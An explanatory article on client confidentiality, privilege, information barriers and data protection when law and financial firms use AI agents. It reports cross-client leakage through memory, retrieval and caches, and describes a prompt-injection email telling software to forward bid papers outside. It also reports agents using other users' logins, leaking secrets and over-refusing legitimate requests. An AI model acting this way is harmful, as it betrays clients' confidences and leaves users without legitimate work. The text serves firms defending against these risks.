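# Client confidentiality when law and finance firms use AI agents: privilege, information barriers and data protection

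## What an AI agent does with client files, and which duties apply

Client confidentiality obliges lawyers, bankers and other advisers to keep what they learn about their clients to themselves. It rests on rules of evidence, professional discipline, market regulation and data protection law, each of which protects something different. Firms have long met these obligations largely by controlling which employees could open which files, but many now let AI agents open the files too.

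An agent is a language model that plans steps and acts through tools such as search, email and file access, with limited human direction. The provider is the company that runs the model or the agent product for the firm. A matter is one piece of work for one client, with its own file.

### From chatbot to agent

A lawyer using a chatbot chooses what to paste in, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. An agent is given a goal and does much of this itself. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) illustrates the difference with a discovery response (a reply to an opponent's demand for documents or answers). A chatbot drafts the response when a lawyer asks for it, whereas an agent might start drafting when it detects a new file, then email the draft to the client, put the filing deadline in the calendar and update the case management system without further input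 from the lawyer.

An AI agent can need broad access even for a routine task. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) quotes a draft ethics opinion about an agent that manages a lawyer's calendar. The Florida Bar had not yet adopted the opinion in early December 2026. To manage the calendar, the agent might review the lawyer's email, record and transcribe meetings, notify the people invited and write agendas. A firm that thinks it has bought a scheduling tool may therefore have given software broad access to its correspondence and a way to write to outsiders.

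In *LLM Agents in Law*, a survey of legal agents, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify planning, memory and tool use as what an agent adds to a language model. Planning breaks a long job into steps. Tools let the agent fetch real statutes and documents, which reduces invented citations. The tool is often a retrieval index, a searchable store of the firm's documents from which the agent pulls passages into its working text. Memory keeps the agent's work on a case consistent over weeks. An agent that keeps notes or state from one task to the next has persistent memory.

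Features such as search and memory make the agent useful, but they also move client information around. *Exposing the Risk Surface of Agentic AI in the Practice of Law* (Murray, 2026) lists "memory leakage" and misuse of tools among the new risks. A firm could make the agent safer by switching off search and memory, but this would make it less useful.

Definitions of an AI agent differ on how much autonomy it must have. Ruppert, an executive of FINRA, which oversees US broker-dealers, describes agents in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* as completing tasks "without human intervention". Alabama's definition includes systems that work with minimal oversight. For confidentiality, an agent's access to data matters at least as much as its autonomy. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tells lawyers to match their care to a tool's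 autonomy and access. It distinguishes between isolated prompt-based tools, tools connected to other applications, and autonomous agents with continuing access to data. It also warns that a badly configured agent may disclose confidential information "across different matters".

### Four clients and one agent

Suppose a law firm runs one agent for four clients. A, B and C are rival bidders for the same publicly traded company. D is a lender with an unrelated loan to document. The bidders have agreed that the firm may act for all three, provided that separate teams do the work and share no information. Many firms would decline this work, and conflict rules may forbid it in some places, but the example needs a sharp rivalry. The agent can search the whole document store and reads incoming email from outsiders, including the target company's advisers, D's borrower and people unknown to the firm.

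A has told its lawyers that it will pay up to $42 a share and no more.

Now a lawyer on B's team asks the agent for a memo on how high B should bid in the next round. The agent searches the retrieval index, which ranks passages by how closely they resemble the query. Hardly anything in the firm resembles B's bid as closely as A's bid for the same company, so A's file will come up near the top unless something blocks it. D's loan papers probably won't appear at all. The agent copies the top-ranked passages into its working text and writes the memo. It may also save a note about the likely price for later use.

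In the shared-agent problem, one agent serves several clients, and information it reads for one ends up in its work for another. Nobody has attacked the firm, every document is genuine, and the agent has done roughly what the lawyer asked.

The mixed-trust problem instead arises when an agent reads together material from sources of different reliability (mixed-trust input), such as a client's file and an opponent's email. Suppose a stranger emails A's team and adds a line at the bottom instructing any software that processes the email to forward the latest bid papers to an outside address. A trainee would report the email, but an agent may obey it. Text that an agent wrongly obeys as an instruction is called a prompt injection.

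These two problems are separate. If the agent worked only for A, a stranger's email could still draw out A's ceiling. A's ceiling could also turn up in B's memo if the agent served all four clients but received no incoming email. Formal access rules, which fix in software what the agent may open for each matter, greatly reduce the shared-agent problem. They help much less when a hostile email arrives while the agent is properly working on A's matter with A's file open. In a firm with both problems, an email sent to B's team could also cause the agent to open A's papers.

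Human review also works better against the stranger's email than against the memo. The Alabama State Bar recommends a documented human checkpoint before an agent acts on a client matter. A lawyer who sees bid papers about to leave for an unknown address can stop them. The checkpoint does little about the memo, because the natural reviewer is the lawyer on B's team who asked for it. By the time that lawyer spots the $42 in the draft, B's side has already learned A's ceiling.

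### The duties

None of these duties falls on the agent. Meyers, who runs the US law firm Akerman, and Adler, who runs its AI governance, write in *Who supervises the system?* (2026) that an agent has "no license to lose". US and UK regulators take the same position. Ruppert reminds US broker-dealers that FINRA's rules apply whatever technology they use, and the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, holds organisations responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or build into their systems.

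**Privilege and work product.** Attorney-client privilege is the right to withhold from courts and opponents confidential communications between lawyer and client made for legal advice. It is the client's right rather than a duty of the firm, but the firm has to avoid losing it. Work product is material that a party or its lawyer prepares for litigation, and a separate US rule protects it from disclosure to the opponent. Minnesota's Rule of Evidence 502, as published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, covers material prepared "in anticipation of litigation or for trial", so A's bid papers would mostly fall outside it because there is no lawsuit yet. In England and Wales, the term "legal professional privilege" covers both confidential legal advice and material for litigation.

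Privilege and work-product protection can be waived, usually by disclosing the material to an outsider. US law has not settled whether an AI provider counts as that kind of outsider. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a New York federal court denied protection to a defendant's own exchanges with a chatbot.

**The duty of confidentiality** is a lawyer's professional duty not to reveal client information. It is wider than privilege, and disciplinary bodies enforce it. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information*, it applies both in and outside court and extends to all information relating to the representation, "whatever its source". The rule therefore covers a newspaper cutting in A's file, a remark from A's banker and A's own emails. Minnesota does let a lawyer reveal unprivileged information if the client has not asked for secrecy and the lawyer reasonably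 believes that disclosure would neither embarrass the client nor be likely to harm it. This exception would not cover a bid ceiling, because disclosing it would be likely to harm the client.

According to the D.C. Bar, the District of Columbia's confidentiality rule distinguishes "confidences", meaning privileged information, from other client "secrets". A lawyer must protect both and may not use either for a third person's advantage, so a lawyer can break the rule without disclosing anything.

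**Information barriers.** An information barrier, also called a Chinese wall, an ethical wall or a screen, is a set of rules and technical limits that keep information in one part of a firm from another part. Law firms build barriers because of conflicts between clients, and the New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accordingly has a guideline on conflicts of interest, separate from confidentiality. Financial firms build them mainly around inside information, which is material non-public information about a security or its issuer. Trading on it is unlawful, so a bank whose advisers know about a client's takeover bid must keep that information from its traders.

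An information barrier is mainly a means of meeting other duties, and a firm has to set it up deliberately because sharing is the default inside a law firm. Minnesota's comments allow lawyers in the same firm to tell each other about a client in the course of the firm's practice, unless the client has confined the information to particular lawyers. An agent with firm-wide search follows that default everywhere, even where a client has opted out. 商傳媒's *法律AI恐洩漏機密 律所築防火牆防利益衝突踩紅線* (2026), a Taiwanese digest of a US trade article, warns that AI tools such as Harvey and Legora may get past ethical walls if nothing checks permissions at the moment of the search. It recommends a type of product to fix this but reports no actual leak.

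**Data protection.** EU and UK law protects information about any identifiable living person, including A's finance director, B's secretary and the stranger who sent the email. It does not protect companies as such. The controller decides why and how personal data are used, and the processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. In the example, the firm would normally be a controller and the provider its processor. The ICO lists allocating these roles along the supply chain as one of the new difficulties with agents. The United States has no general federal equivalent to these laws.

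| Duty | Whom it protects | Who enforces it | What counts as a breach | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney-client privilege (US) | The client, against courts and opponents | The court that hears the dispute | Waiver, usually by disclosure to an outsider | The opponent can demand the communication and use it as evidence |
| Lawyer's duty of confidentiality (US; similar duties in the UK and EU) | The client, against everyone | Disciplinary bodies; the client can also sue | Revealing client information without consent or another lawful ground; careless safeguarding | Discipline, up to loss of the licence to practise; damages |
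| Information barrier (US, UK, EU) | Clients with conflicting interests; in finance, also other investors | Courts and professional bodies for law firms; market regulators for financial firms | Information reaches someone on the wrong side | The firm may have to drop a client; regulators may impose penalties; anyone who trades on inside information faces liability |
| Data protection (UK, EU) | Identifiable living people, clients or not | Data protection regulators and courts | Using personal data unlawfully or beyond what the task needs; failing to keep them secure | Orders, fines and compensation claims; a duty to report some breaches |

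### One number in the wrong memo

In the memo for B, the agent might quote a sentence from an email that A sent its lawyers when asking for advice. The email names A's finance director, and the quoted sentence states that the director thinks the target is overpriced and will not go above $42 a share.

At first, only one lawyer on B's team has the memo on screen. Privilege is very probably intact, since the email has not left the firm that A hired, and A can still refuse to hand it to an opponent in court. But the information barrier has already failed. This breaks the condition on which A agreed to share a law firm with its rivals, so the ordinary permission for colleagues to share client information no longer applies. Anyone who buys the target's shares because of the number risks liability for insider dealing. If the firm is in the UK or the EU, data protection law is also a concern, because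 B's team is reading a named person's private opinion that it had no need to see.

It is less obvious whether the firm has broken its duty of confidentiality. Minnesota forbids a lawyer to reveal client information *knowingly*, and no one at the firm knew what the agent would quote. The case would then depend on a separate paragraph of the rule, which requires reasonable efforts to prevent accidental disclosure and unauthorised access. Under the comments to the rule, a leak does not violate that paragraph if the firm made such efforts. What counts as reasonable depends on how sensitive the information is, how likely a leak would be without further safeguards, and how expensive, difficult to put in place and disruptive to the work those safeguards would be. A firm that let one agent search three rival bidders' files with no barrier between them would struggle on the first two factors. If B's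 lawyer notices the $42 and quietly advises B to offer $43, the lawyer can no longer plead ignorance. In the District of Columbia, that is use of A's secret for a third person's advantage.

The lawyer then sends the memo to B without reading it closely. An outsider now has A's privileged communication, which puts the privilege in real doubt. The privilege may survive, because US courts deciding whether an accidental disclosure amounts to waiver commonly look at how careful the firm was beforehand and how fast it acted afterwards. But even if a judge keeps the email out of evidence, B's directors still know the number, and the firm has breached A's confidence.

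The duty of confidentiality would cover A's $42 ceiling even if the figure had never been privileged. For example, A's banker might have mentioned it to the firm over lunch, for reasons unrelated to legal advice.

If the agent, looking for an example of financing terms, copies D's interest margin into the memo for B, the firm has disclosed D's information without D's consent. D can complain about this even though it competes with none of the firm's other clients and no information barrier surrounds its file.

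## Tracing where one client's information can reach another

A's $42 ceiling reached B's memo through the retrieval index, but the agent also holds or passes client information in other places: its working text, its persistent memory, a cache of earlier computation, the accounts and passwords it uses for tools, the logs, and the copies the provider keeps. To know whether A's information can reach B, a firm has to check each one.

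Information can cross from A to B through disclosure or influence. In disclosure, A's information itself appears in the work for B, as the $42 did. In influence, A's aims or figures shape the advice, even though the memo quotes nothing of A's. For example, an agent that has read A's ceiling might recommend that B offer $43 and justify the number entirely from public share prices. Searching the memo for A's words and figures would catch disclosure but miss influence.

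### Working text and the retrieval index

The working text is everything the model receives before it produces its next step: the firm's standing instructions, the conversation so far, retrieved passages and the results of tools. The model normally retains nothing between requests, so the agent's software has to supply this text each time. A's information can therefore affect B's memo only if it was already in B's session or something brought it in. In the simplest case, a lawyer works on A's matter in the morning and D's in the afternoon in the same session. To spot this, the firm needs a saved copy of the working text that shows which matter each passage came from.

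The retrieval index holds its own copies of passages, so restricting who can open A's original file doesn't stop B's team from retrieving them unless the index applies the same restriction. A firm can check the search log for queries from B's team that returned passages from A's file. Any such result means A's information has entered B's working text, even if the finished memo never uses it. A firm can test for this in advance by putting an invented figure in a dummy file on A's matter and searching for it from B's matter.

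### Persistent memory

Agents write notes to improve their later work, often without any check on who may read them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group's agent that learns one scientist's experimental methods and saves them in shared notes. When a colleague asks what the group is doing, the agent summarises the notes and reveals unpublished work. Similarly, the law firm's agent might finish A's bid paper and save a note that bidders for the target will probably stop near $42. The note doesn't name A, so a search for A's name won't find it.

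An access check can also test the wrong thing. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined a memory service whose customers divide their agents into groups. The service identified the requesting agent, but when an agent requested a record by its ID, the software checked only that the record belonged to the same customer. An agent without the necessary clearance could therefore read another group's record. After a fix on 31 May 2026, 36 repeat attempts failed. If the customer were a law firm and the groups were its client teams, the original check would have kept other firms out but let B's agent read A's notes.

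Removing the $42 from the notes may not be enough either. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tests whether agents combine records from different sessions and disclose facts that no single record states. Suppose one note records that A has $4.2 billion to spend on the purchase, and another that the target has 100 million shares. Dividing the first figure by the second gives $42 a share. The tests suggest that agents disclosed less partly because their searches missed some relevant records. A firm that improves its agent's search could therefore make such leaks more likely.

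Shared notes can also let one client's preferences influence work for another. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) found that sharing experience between users' agents helps most when an agent has little relevant experience of its own, but that other users' preferences can interfere. To trace information or influence between clients, a firm needs to record the matter on which the agent wrote each note and every later task in which an agent read it.

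### Tool accounts and passwords

An agent uses accounts to reach email, document stores, client portals and data rooms (online stores where a company shows documents to bidders). If it logs in with client A's account while working for client B, it can read A's documents at their source, and barriers in the firm's own index won't prevent this.

In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 763 past logins from 99 users of a simulated set of apps into one shared memory. For 84.7% of the apps that a task needed, the agent's search brought up somebody else's login. The agents rarely used it. With ordinary notes, a DeepSeek model did so in at most 3 of 60 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30.

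In a harsher test, So and colleagues removed the user's own login and supplied another person's, worded as if it were the user's. Each of the seven models, which included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, used that login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15 runs. The test was designed to provoke mistakes, so these rates don't show how often an agent would go wrong in ordinary use. But a firm could create similar conditions by accident if a new matter had no login yet and the agent's notes contained an old login without a client's name.

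An agent can complete a task successfully while acting through another user's account, as happened in 29 runs that passed the benchmark's own check. In the email app, most of the misuse was reading the other person's mail. The study's audit of harm did not count this because reading left the account unchanged, but for a law firm the reading itself is the problem. The firm would see it in the access log of the mailbox or data room, as a login by A while the agent was working for B. If the agent uses one firm-wide account, the access log will show only the agent's name, and the firm will have to match the times against the agent's own log.

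### The cache of earlier computation

As a model reads, it computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each token (a word or part of a word) and refers back to them as it continues. A KV cache stores these numbers so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. If an agent uses the same running session for client A and then client B, the cache still holds A's text in this numerical form, and the model can draw on all of it while working for B.

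Separate requests share much less. A provider can reuse cached computation when a new request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that a shared cache of this kind matches requests by text alone, regardless of which customer sent them. Reuse makes a request faster or cheaper, so B can learn that somebody recently submitted the same text. It doesn't give A's text to B, whose request must already contain the same words. But if B had obtained what looked like A's draft offer letter, a faster or cheaper request could help confirm that the draft was genuine.

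Large providers restrict cache reuse to limit this risk. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI separates caches by organisation. On its own service, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, separates them by workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account. For Claude models on Google Cloud, *KeyPooling* puts the boundary at the organisation, but Google Cloud's *Prompt caching* puts it at the project, so a firm using Claude this way should ask Google which boundary applies. None of these boundaries separates A from B if the firm runs both matters in the same workspace or project.

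A firm that buys model access through an intermediary may also share a cache with other firms, because the intermediary may send all its customers' requests through one provider account. Sun and colleagues tested five open-source gateways that pass requests on to providers. None gave each customer a separate provider account by default, and all five let one customer detect another's cached text when they shared an account. On OpenRouter, a large commercial intermediary, they found the same problem for 12 of the 28 model listings they tested.

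The provider's usage figures give some evidence of whether a request reused cached material. Anthropic keeps cached material for five minutes by default, or for an hour at extra cost, and reports cache reads to the customer (*Prompt caching*). The first request on a new matter might reuse the firm's standing instructions, but it should not reuse anything from another client's file.

Some applications also store answers and return them when someone repeats a question. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) warns that customers can receive each other's data if the application looks up stored material without checking whose it is. B's team could then ask a question that A's team had asked earlier and receive A's answer word for word. The firm would see an answer delivered with no matching request to the model.

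### Logs and the provider's copies

To trace how one client's information reached another, a firm needs logs of what the agent searched for, read and sent. Detailed logs create another copy of the first client's papers, often controlled by the IT department or the agent's vendor rather than that client's legal team. A support engineer might read the logs, or the agent might search them for help with a later task. The firm therefore needs to record who opens which logs. Keeping no logs would avoid the extra copy, but the firm could not then find most of the other cases where information passed between clients.

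The provider may keep copies too. Anthropic offers some customers "zero data retention", under which it does not store their prompts or the model's answers. However, Anthropic's *API and data retention* requires 30 days' retention for Claude Fable 5.2 unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception. *Covered Models* applies a 30-day minimum to the models it lists, even when a customer uses them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic may keep the material longer for a safety investigation or to meet a legal duty. Outside tools have their own retention rules, so a web search service may keep a query that contains A's price.

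Anthropic does not train its models on retained data without the customer's express permission, so these copies would not ordinarily end up in an answer for B. The main risk is that people at the provider, or someone with the legal power to demand the data, will read them. A firm usually can't see when this happens, so it has to rely on the contract, its retention settings and what the provider reports.

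### Influence when nothing is quoted

Gupta, Krier and Matlin (2026), in *When Goals Leak Across Relationships*, tested whether one client's aims change the decisions a model makes for another. They used OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and 20 invented market scenarios in which two clients had opposed aims. In the paper's example, one client needs cash for payroll and won't lock money up for more than 30 days, while the other wants long-term growth. The clients take turns in one session with a shared cache. The client that needs cash then asks where to put its spare funds, and the model can choose short-term government bills and overnight deposits, private equity funds with a five-year lock-up, or a mixture. Each scenario was also run with the clients' aims swapped, so that a general preference for safe investments would not be mistaken for favouring one client.

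A small model might choose badly even with only one client, so the researchers ran isolated-client controls, in which the model faced the same decision without the other client's material. They counted only the 150 decisions where the model followed the client's aim in the control. With both clients' material in the session, the model departed from the current client's aim in 33 of these decisions (22.0%, 95% confidence interval 16.1 to 29.3%). It chose the opposing client's option in 17 (11.3%) and the mixture in the other 16. The interval treats the 150 decisions as independent, but they come from only 20 scenarios, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

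Gupta and colleagues then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify which client a stated aim belonged to, using the cached numbers for that aim. They excluded the numbers for the client labels themselves. On scenarios not seen in training, the probe scored 0.481 at the first layer of the network and 0.982 at layer 15, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The cache therefore held the information needed to tell the clients' aims apart, even though the model sometimes followed the wrong one.

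To test whether this information affected decisions, the researchers set the cached numbers for the rival's aims to zero, a method called ablation. They measured the ratio of the probability of the current client's option to that of the rival's. Ablating the values in layers 12 to 20 raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.704 on average, which roughly doubles the ratio. Ablating the keys raised it by 0.464. Ablating the same amount of the rival's other text had less effect. When the researchers ablated the current client's own aims instead, the model shifted towards the rival's option in all 20 scenarios.

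However, ablation did not correct most of the bad decisions. In a larger set of 640 decisions, the model had failed to choose the current client's option in 166, and ablating the rival's values corrected 23 of these. The experiment also does not show whether the model attached an aim to the wrong client, looked up the wrong aim, or weighed two correctly labelled aims badly.

Clearing the cache between clients won't prevent interference if client A's text stays in the conversation. When Gupta and colleagues had the model reprocess the whole conversation from text instead of using the cache, it still chose the rival's option in 2.6% of early decisions for each client. In late decisions, the rate rose to 7.7% for one client and 15.8% for the other. The two methods presented the conversation to the model differently, so the gap between these rates and the cached ones can't be attributed to the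 cache alone.

The 22.0% figure is not an estimate for a law firm's agent, because the model is small, the scenarios are invented, and real clients' aims seldom conflict so neatly. A stronger model might keep the clients apart much better, but a firm's files may not label each client's aims as clearly as the experiment did. A firm can use the isolated-client control itself by running B's question several times with A's material available to the agent and several times without it, then comparing the advice. Repeated runs matter because an agent's answers can vary by chance.

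### Tests on newer models

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on work for several people at once. In one test, the model controlled access to confidential material such as a salary database. Authorised and unauthorised users questioned it over several rounds, some falsely claiming to have permission. The researchers scored each model out of 100 for privacy (withholding material from unauthorised users) and for utility (serving authorised ones). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for utility. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1 and 84.1, and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, scored 98.1 and 92.9.

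Privacy scores often fell as a conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, so a firm that tested it with a single question would have missed most of the problem. Average scores also may not show how many conversations contain a leak. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a final privacy score of 77.8, but it disclosed something to an unauthorised user in 36.3% of conversations.

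To see whether serving several people caused the leaks, Yang and colleagues reran the conversations for four older models with only one user speaking. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score then fell by 6.6 points over the conversation, compared with 20.2 when the other users were present. GPT-5.2, by contrast, leaked in none of the conversations with several users but in 32% of those where it was alone with the attacker. The people and records were invented, and another language model played the users, who were colleagues in one organisation rather than a firm's rival clients.

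An agent can also leak a client's information to the other side in a negotiation, as when A's agent writes to the target's advisers. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduces a 75-item benchmark for this and tests 13 models. In one example, the agent sells a car for an owner who asks $15,000 but would secretly accept $12,000. The agent fails if it reveals the lower figure, gives way under pressure, or hints that the owner is keen to sell. Such a hint weakens the owner's position even though it discloses no figure. The agent also fails if it refuses the owner's reasonable requests.

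Nine models failed in at most 20% of runs, one failed in 46%, and three failed in 53.6 to 75.3%. The three worst models mostly failed by refusing legitimate requests. They leaked in 3% of runs on the main set of 36 items, compared with 12% for the nine best. A firm that looked only at the overall failure rate could therefore pick a model that leaks more. On 24 new items, the nine best leaked in 18% of runs. Another language model played the opponent, and a skilled human negotiator might extract more.

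*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on newer models. A second model tried to work out the client's private facts from each reply, and the researchers gave more weight to the more damaging facts. Claude Opus 4.8 had a leakage score of 11.27% and GPT-5.5 had 19.31%. These figures measure how much of the private information the opponent could recover, not the share of conversations with a leak. Huang and colleagues also tested whether misleading material from outsiders changed an agent's decisions, a different kind of influence from the one Gupta and colleagues measured.

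None of these three studies compared a model's advice to one client with and without a rival client's material. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) describes a benchmark, PersistBench, that comes closer. It includes 200 cases in which memories from an unrelated part of a user's life may wrongly affect an answer. But the memories all belong to the same user, so the benchmark does not measure how often a current frontier model would let client A's aims shape its advice to client B.

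### A map of the example agent

Suppose A's lawyer uses the agent on Monday to write a bid paper containing the $42 ceiling. By that evening, the figure may be in the session's working text and its cache, the index, a saved note, the firm's logs and the provider's copy. Deleting the bid paper from A's file would not remove most of these copies. The map below assumes that the firm has not yet separated its clients' data, keeps all four clients in one workspace and buys directly from the provider.

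| Place | Who or what can read it | Crossing it allows | Where the firm would see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working text | The agent during that session | If one session serves A and B, the agent quotes A's ceiling to B or lets A's aims shape B's advice | Saved working text; repeat runs without A's material |
| Retrieval index | The agent on any client's matter | A's email or D's interest margin enters B's memo | Search log showing a query from one matter and a passage from another |
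| Persistent memory | The agent on any later task | A note about the likely price passes from A's work to B's or C's | Record of where the agent wrote each note and which tasks read it |
| Tool accounts and passwords | The agent, and anyone else with the login | The agent opens A's mailbox or data room while working for B | Access log of the mailbox or data room |
| KV cache | The model in the same session; later requests that begin with the same text | Disclosure or influence within a session; between sessions, a sign that someone sent the same text before | Cache reads in the provider's usage figures |
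| Stored answers | Anyone whose question matches an earlier one | B's team receives an answer written for A | An answer with no matching request to the model |
| Logs | IT staff, the agent's vendor, and the agent if its search covers them | Someone outside A's team reads A's papers, or the agent reuses them for B | Access record of the log store |
| Provider's retained copies | Authorised provider staff; anyone with legal power to obtain them | A's, B's, C's or D's information reaches someone outside the firm | Contract, retention settings and notices from the provider; the firm usually can't see individual reads |

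## Keeping work with an agent privileged

The provider's copy of A's papers raises a harder privilege question than the law firm's copies, because the provider is neither A nor A's lawyer. If a US court treated each request to the model as a disclosure to an outsider, A could lose privilege even though B had learned nothing.

### What the two protections cover

Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, sets out the usual US test for attorney-client privilege. A communication is privileged if it passes between a client and a lawyer, they intend to keep it confidential and do so, and its purpose is to get or give legal advice. Courts apply the test narrowly because privilege withholds relevant evidence. Privilege protects the communication but not the facts in it. A could refuse to hand over the email that mentions $42, but its finance director might still have to answer questions under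 oath about what A could afford.

Work-product protection in federal civil cases comes mainly from Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(3). The law firm HSF Kramer points out that the rule covers material prepared by a consultant or an insurer, as well as by the party or its lawyer. An opponent who shows substantial need can sometimes obtain this material, but courts rarely make a party hand over its lawyer's opinions about the case.

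A disclosure that waives attorney-client privilege usually leaves work-product protection intact, unless the material reaches an opponent or becomes much more likely to. Because an AI provider is an outsider but seldom an opponent, sharing material with one is more likely to waive privilege than work-product protection.

Suppose A's lawyer asks the agent whether a draft offer letter would bind A to pay $42 a share. The question records what a client told its lawyer, and the lawyer is asking in order to give legal advice, so the main doubt about privilege is whether the question is confidential. If A's finance director typed the same question into a personal chatbot, no lawyer would be involved.

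Text keeps its existing privilege status when an agent reads it. A's email seeking advice was privileged when A sent it, and it stays privileged unless a court finds a waiver. The target's published accounts don't become privileged just because an agent retrieves them for a lawyer. But a user can expose a whole folder to an agent without pasting in any text. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports that a federal magistrate judge held that giving an agent access to a folder counted as submitting the files in it, though she was applying a protective order and not the law of privilege.

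Whether text that the agent writes is privileged depends a lot on what the lawyer does with it. A memo that A's lawyer uses to advise A on the offer letter should qualify. A memo on how high to bid might not, even if a partner wrote it, because advice on price is largely commercial. An email to the target's advisers is not confidential between A and its lawyers. The agent's search queries and saved notes are harder to classify. They can reveal what a lawyer was thinking about, but the privilege rulings of 2026 mostly concern chats that people typed themselves.

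Work-product protection would begin to matter for A's bid papers if the target threatened to sue to block the bid.

### The Heppner decision

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a federal fraud investigation. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, he used Claude to write reports on his likely defence. His lawyers had not asked him to do this, but he entered information they had given him and later shared the results with them. When the FBI searched his home that November, it seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. His lawyers claimed privilege, and the prosecutors agreed not to inspect the documents until the court had ruled. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in Manhattan, ruled for the government from the bench on 10 February 2026 and gave his reasons on 17 February.

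For Rakoff, the fact that Claude is not a lawyer was enough to defeat Heppner's claim of attorney-client privilege. Some commentators had compared a prompt to text typed into an online word processor. Rakoff replied that using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged either, and that privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", here with a licensed professional. This is a good answer to Heppner, who claimed privilege for work done without a lawyer, but it doesn't establish that a lawyer destroys an existing privilege by typing privileged text into software.

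Rakoff also found that the exchanges were not confidential, citing both Heppner's use of an outside company's platform and Anthropic's privacy policy. Under the policy in force in February 2025, Anthropic collected users' prompts and Claude's answers, used them for training, and could disclose them to third parties, including government regulators, even without a subpoena. Because Rakoff did not rely on the policy alone, it is unclear whether stricter contract terms would have changed this part of the ruling.

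Rakoff called the purpose of the exchanges a closer call. Heppner's lawyers said that he had used Claude so that he could talk to them. Because they had not directed him to, Rakoff asked instead whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude, and noted that Claude disclaims giving any. When prosecutors asked it for legal advice, Claude replied that it was not a lawyer and recommended seeing one. That is weak evidence of what Heppner wanted, because plenty of people ask chatbots for legal advice despite such warnings. But Rakoff did not need this ground for his ruling.

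Sending the documents to the lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. Rakoff added in a footnote that even if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had waived the privilege in it, "just as if he had shared it with any other third party". This footnote should worry law firms more than most of the opinion, because it applies to the lawyers' own advice. If A's finance director pasted the firm's advice on the bid into a consumer chatbot, A might have to disclose that advice as well as the chat. Rakoff did not say whether the waiver would extend to other advice on the same subject.

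The work-product claim failed because Heppner's lawyers had not prepared the documents or asked for them. The documents also did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time, although they affected it later. In *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), a magistrate judge in the same court had protected material that a party prepared without a lawyer's direction. Rakoff disagreed with that decision, reasoning that the work-product doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking.

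This is the most disputed part of his opinion. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls the result surprising, and HSF Kramer notes that the civil rule expressly covers material prepared by a party. A criminal rule also protects documents that a defendant makes for the defence, but only from pretrial discovery, and the FBI had seized the documents in this case under a search warrant. A civil litigant would therefore start from a more favourable position.

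### Can an agent be the lawyer's helper?

Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, Claude "might arguably" have functioned like a trained professional who assists a lawyer within the privilege. He cited the Kovel doctrine but did not decide whether it covers an AI tool.

The doctrine comes from *United States v. Kovel* (1961), which concerned an accountant employed by a tax law firm. The federal appeals court for New York compared him to an interpreter. A client who speaks only Polish can bring an interpreter to a meeting with a lawyer without losing privilege, and a client with complicated accounts may need an accountant for a similar reason. Privilege applies only if the client is seeking the lawyer's advice, rather than accounting work or the accountant's own opinion.

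The same court later applied this rule narrowly in *United States v. Ackert* (1999). A lawyer had questioned an investment banker about a proposed transaction in order to advise a client on its tax consequences. The court found that the conversations were not privileged, even though they had helped the lawyer, because the banker was supplying new information rather than helping the lawyer understand what the client had said.

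An agent resembles the accountant in Kovel when it summarises A's financial papers for A's lawyer, but it is more like the banker in Ackert when it searches the market and suggests what the target is worth. One agent may do both within a minute, and a firm that relied on Kovel would have to show which passages came from which kind of work.

The provider fits the doctrine less well because its staff normally explain nothing to the lawyer and may never see the file. It is more like a company that copies a law firm's documents or stores its email, which can handle privileged papers in confidence without interpreting them. A contract can bind the provider to confidentiality, but not the model itself. Rakoff cannot have meant the requirement of a trusting human relationship to apply strictly to every participant, because he thought that directing a client to use Claude might help support a claim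 of privilege.

Commentators also disagree on the more basic question of whether a person who types into a model is communicating with anyone. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs a company that builds AI for courts, criticised Heppner in *The Machine Isn't the Interlocutor*. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the decision against their criticism. If the model is only a tool, a lawyer using it is working alone and doesn't need Kovel, just as a lawyer doesn't need it to use a legal database. If the model counts as a participant, the lawyer has to bring it within the privilege.

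The tool theory helps a client less when the client acts without a lawyer. It treats the chat as something like private notes, and the client must still show that the notes were confidential and meant for a lawyer.

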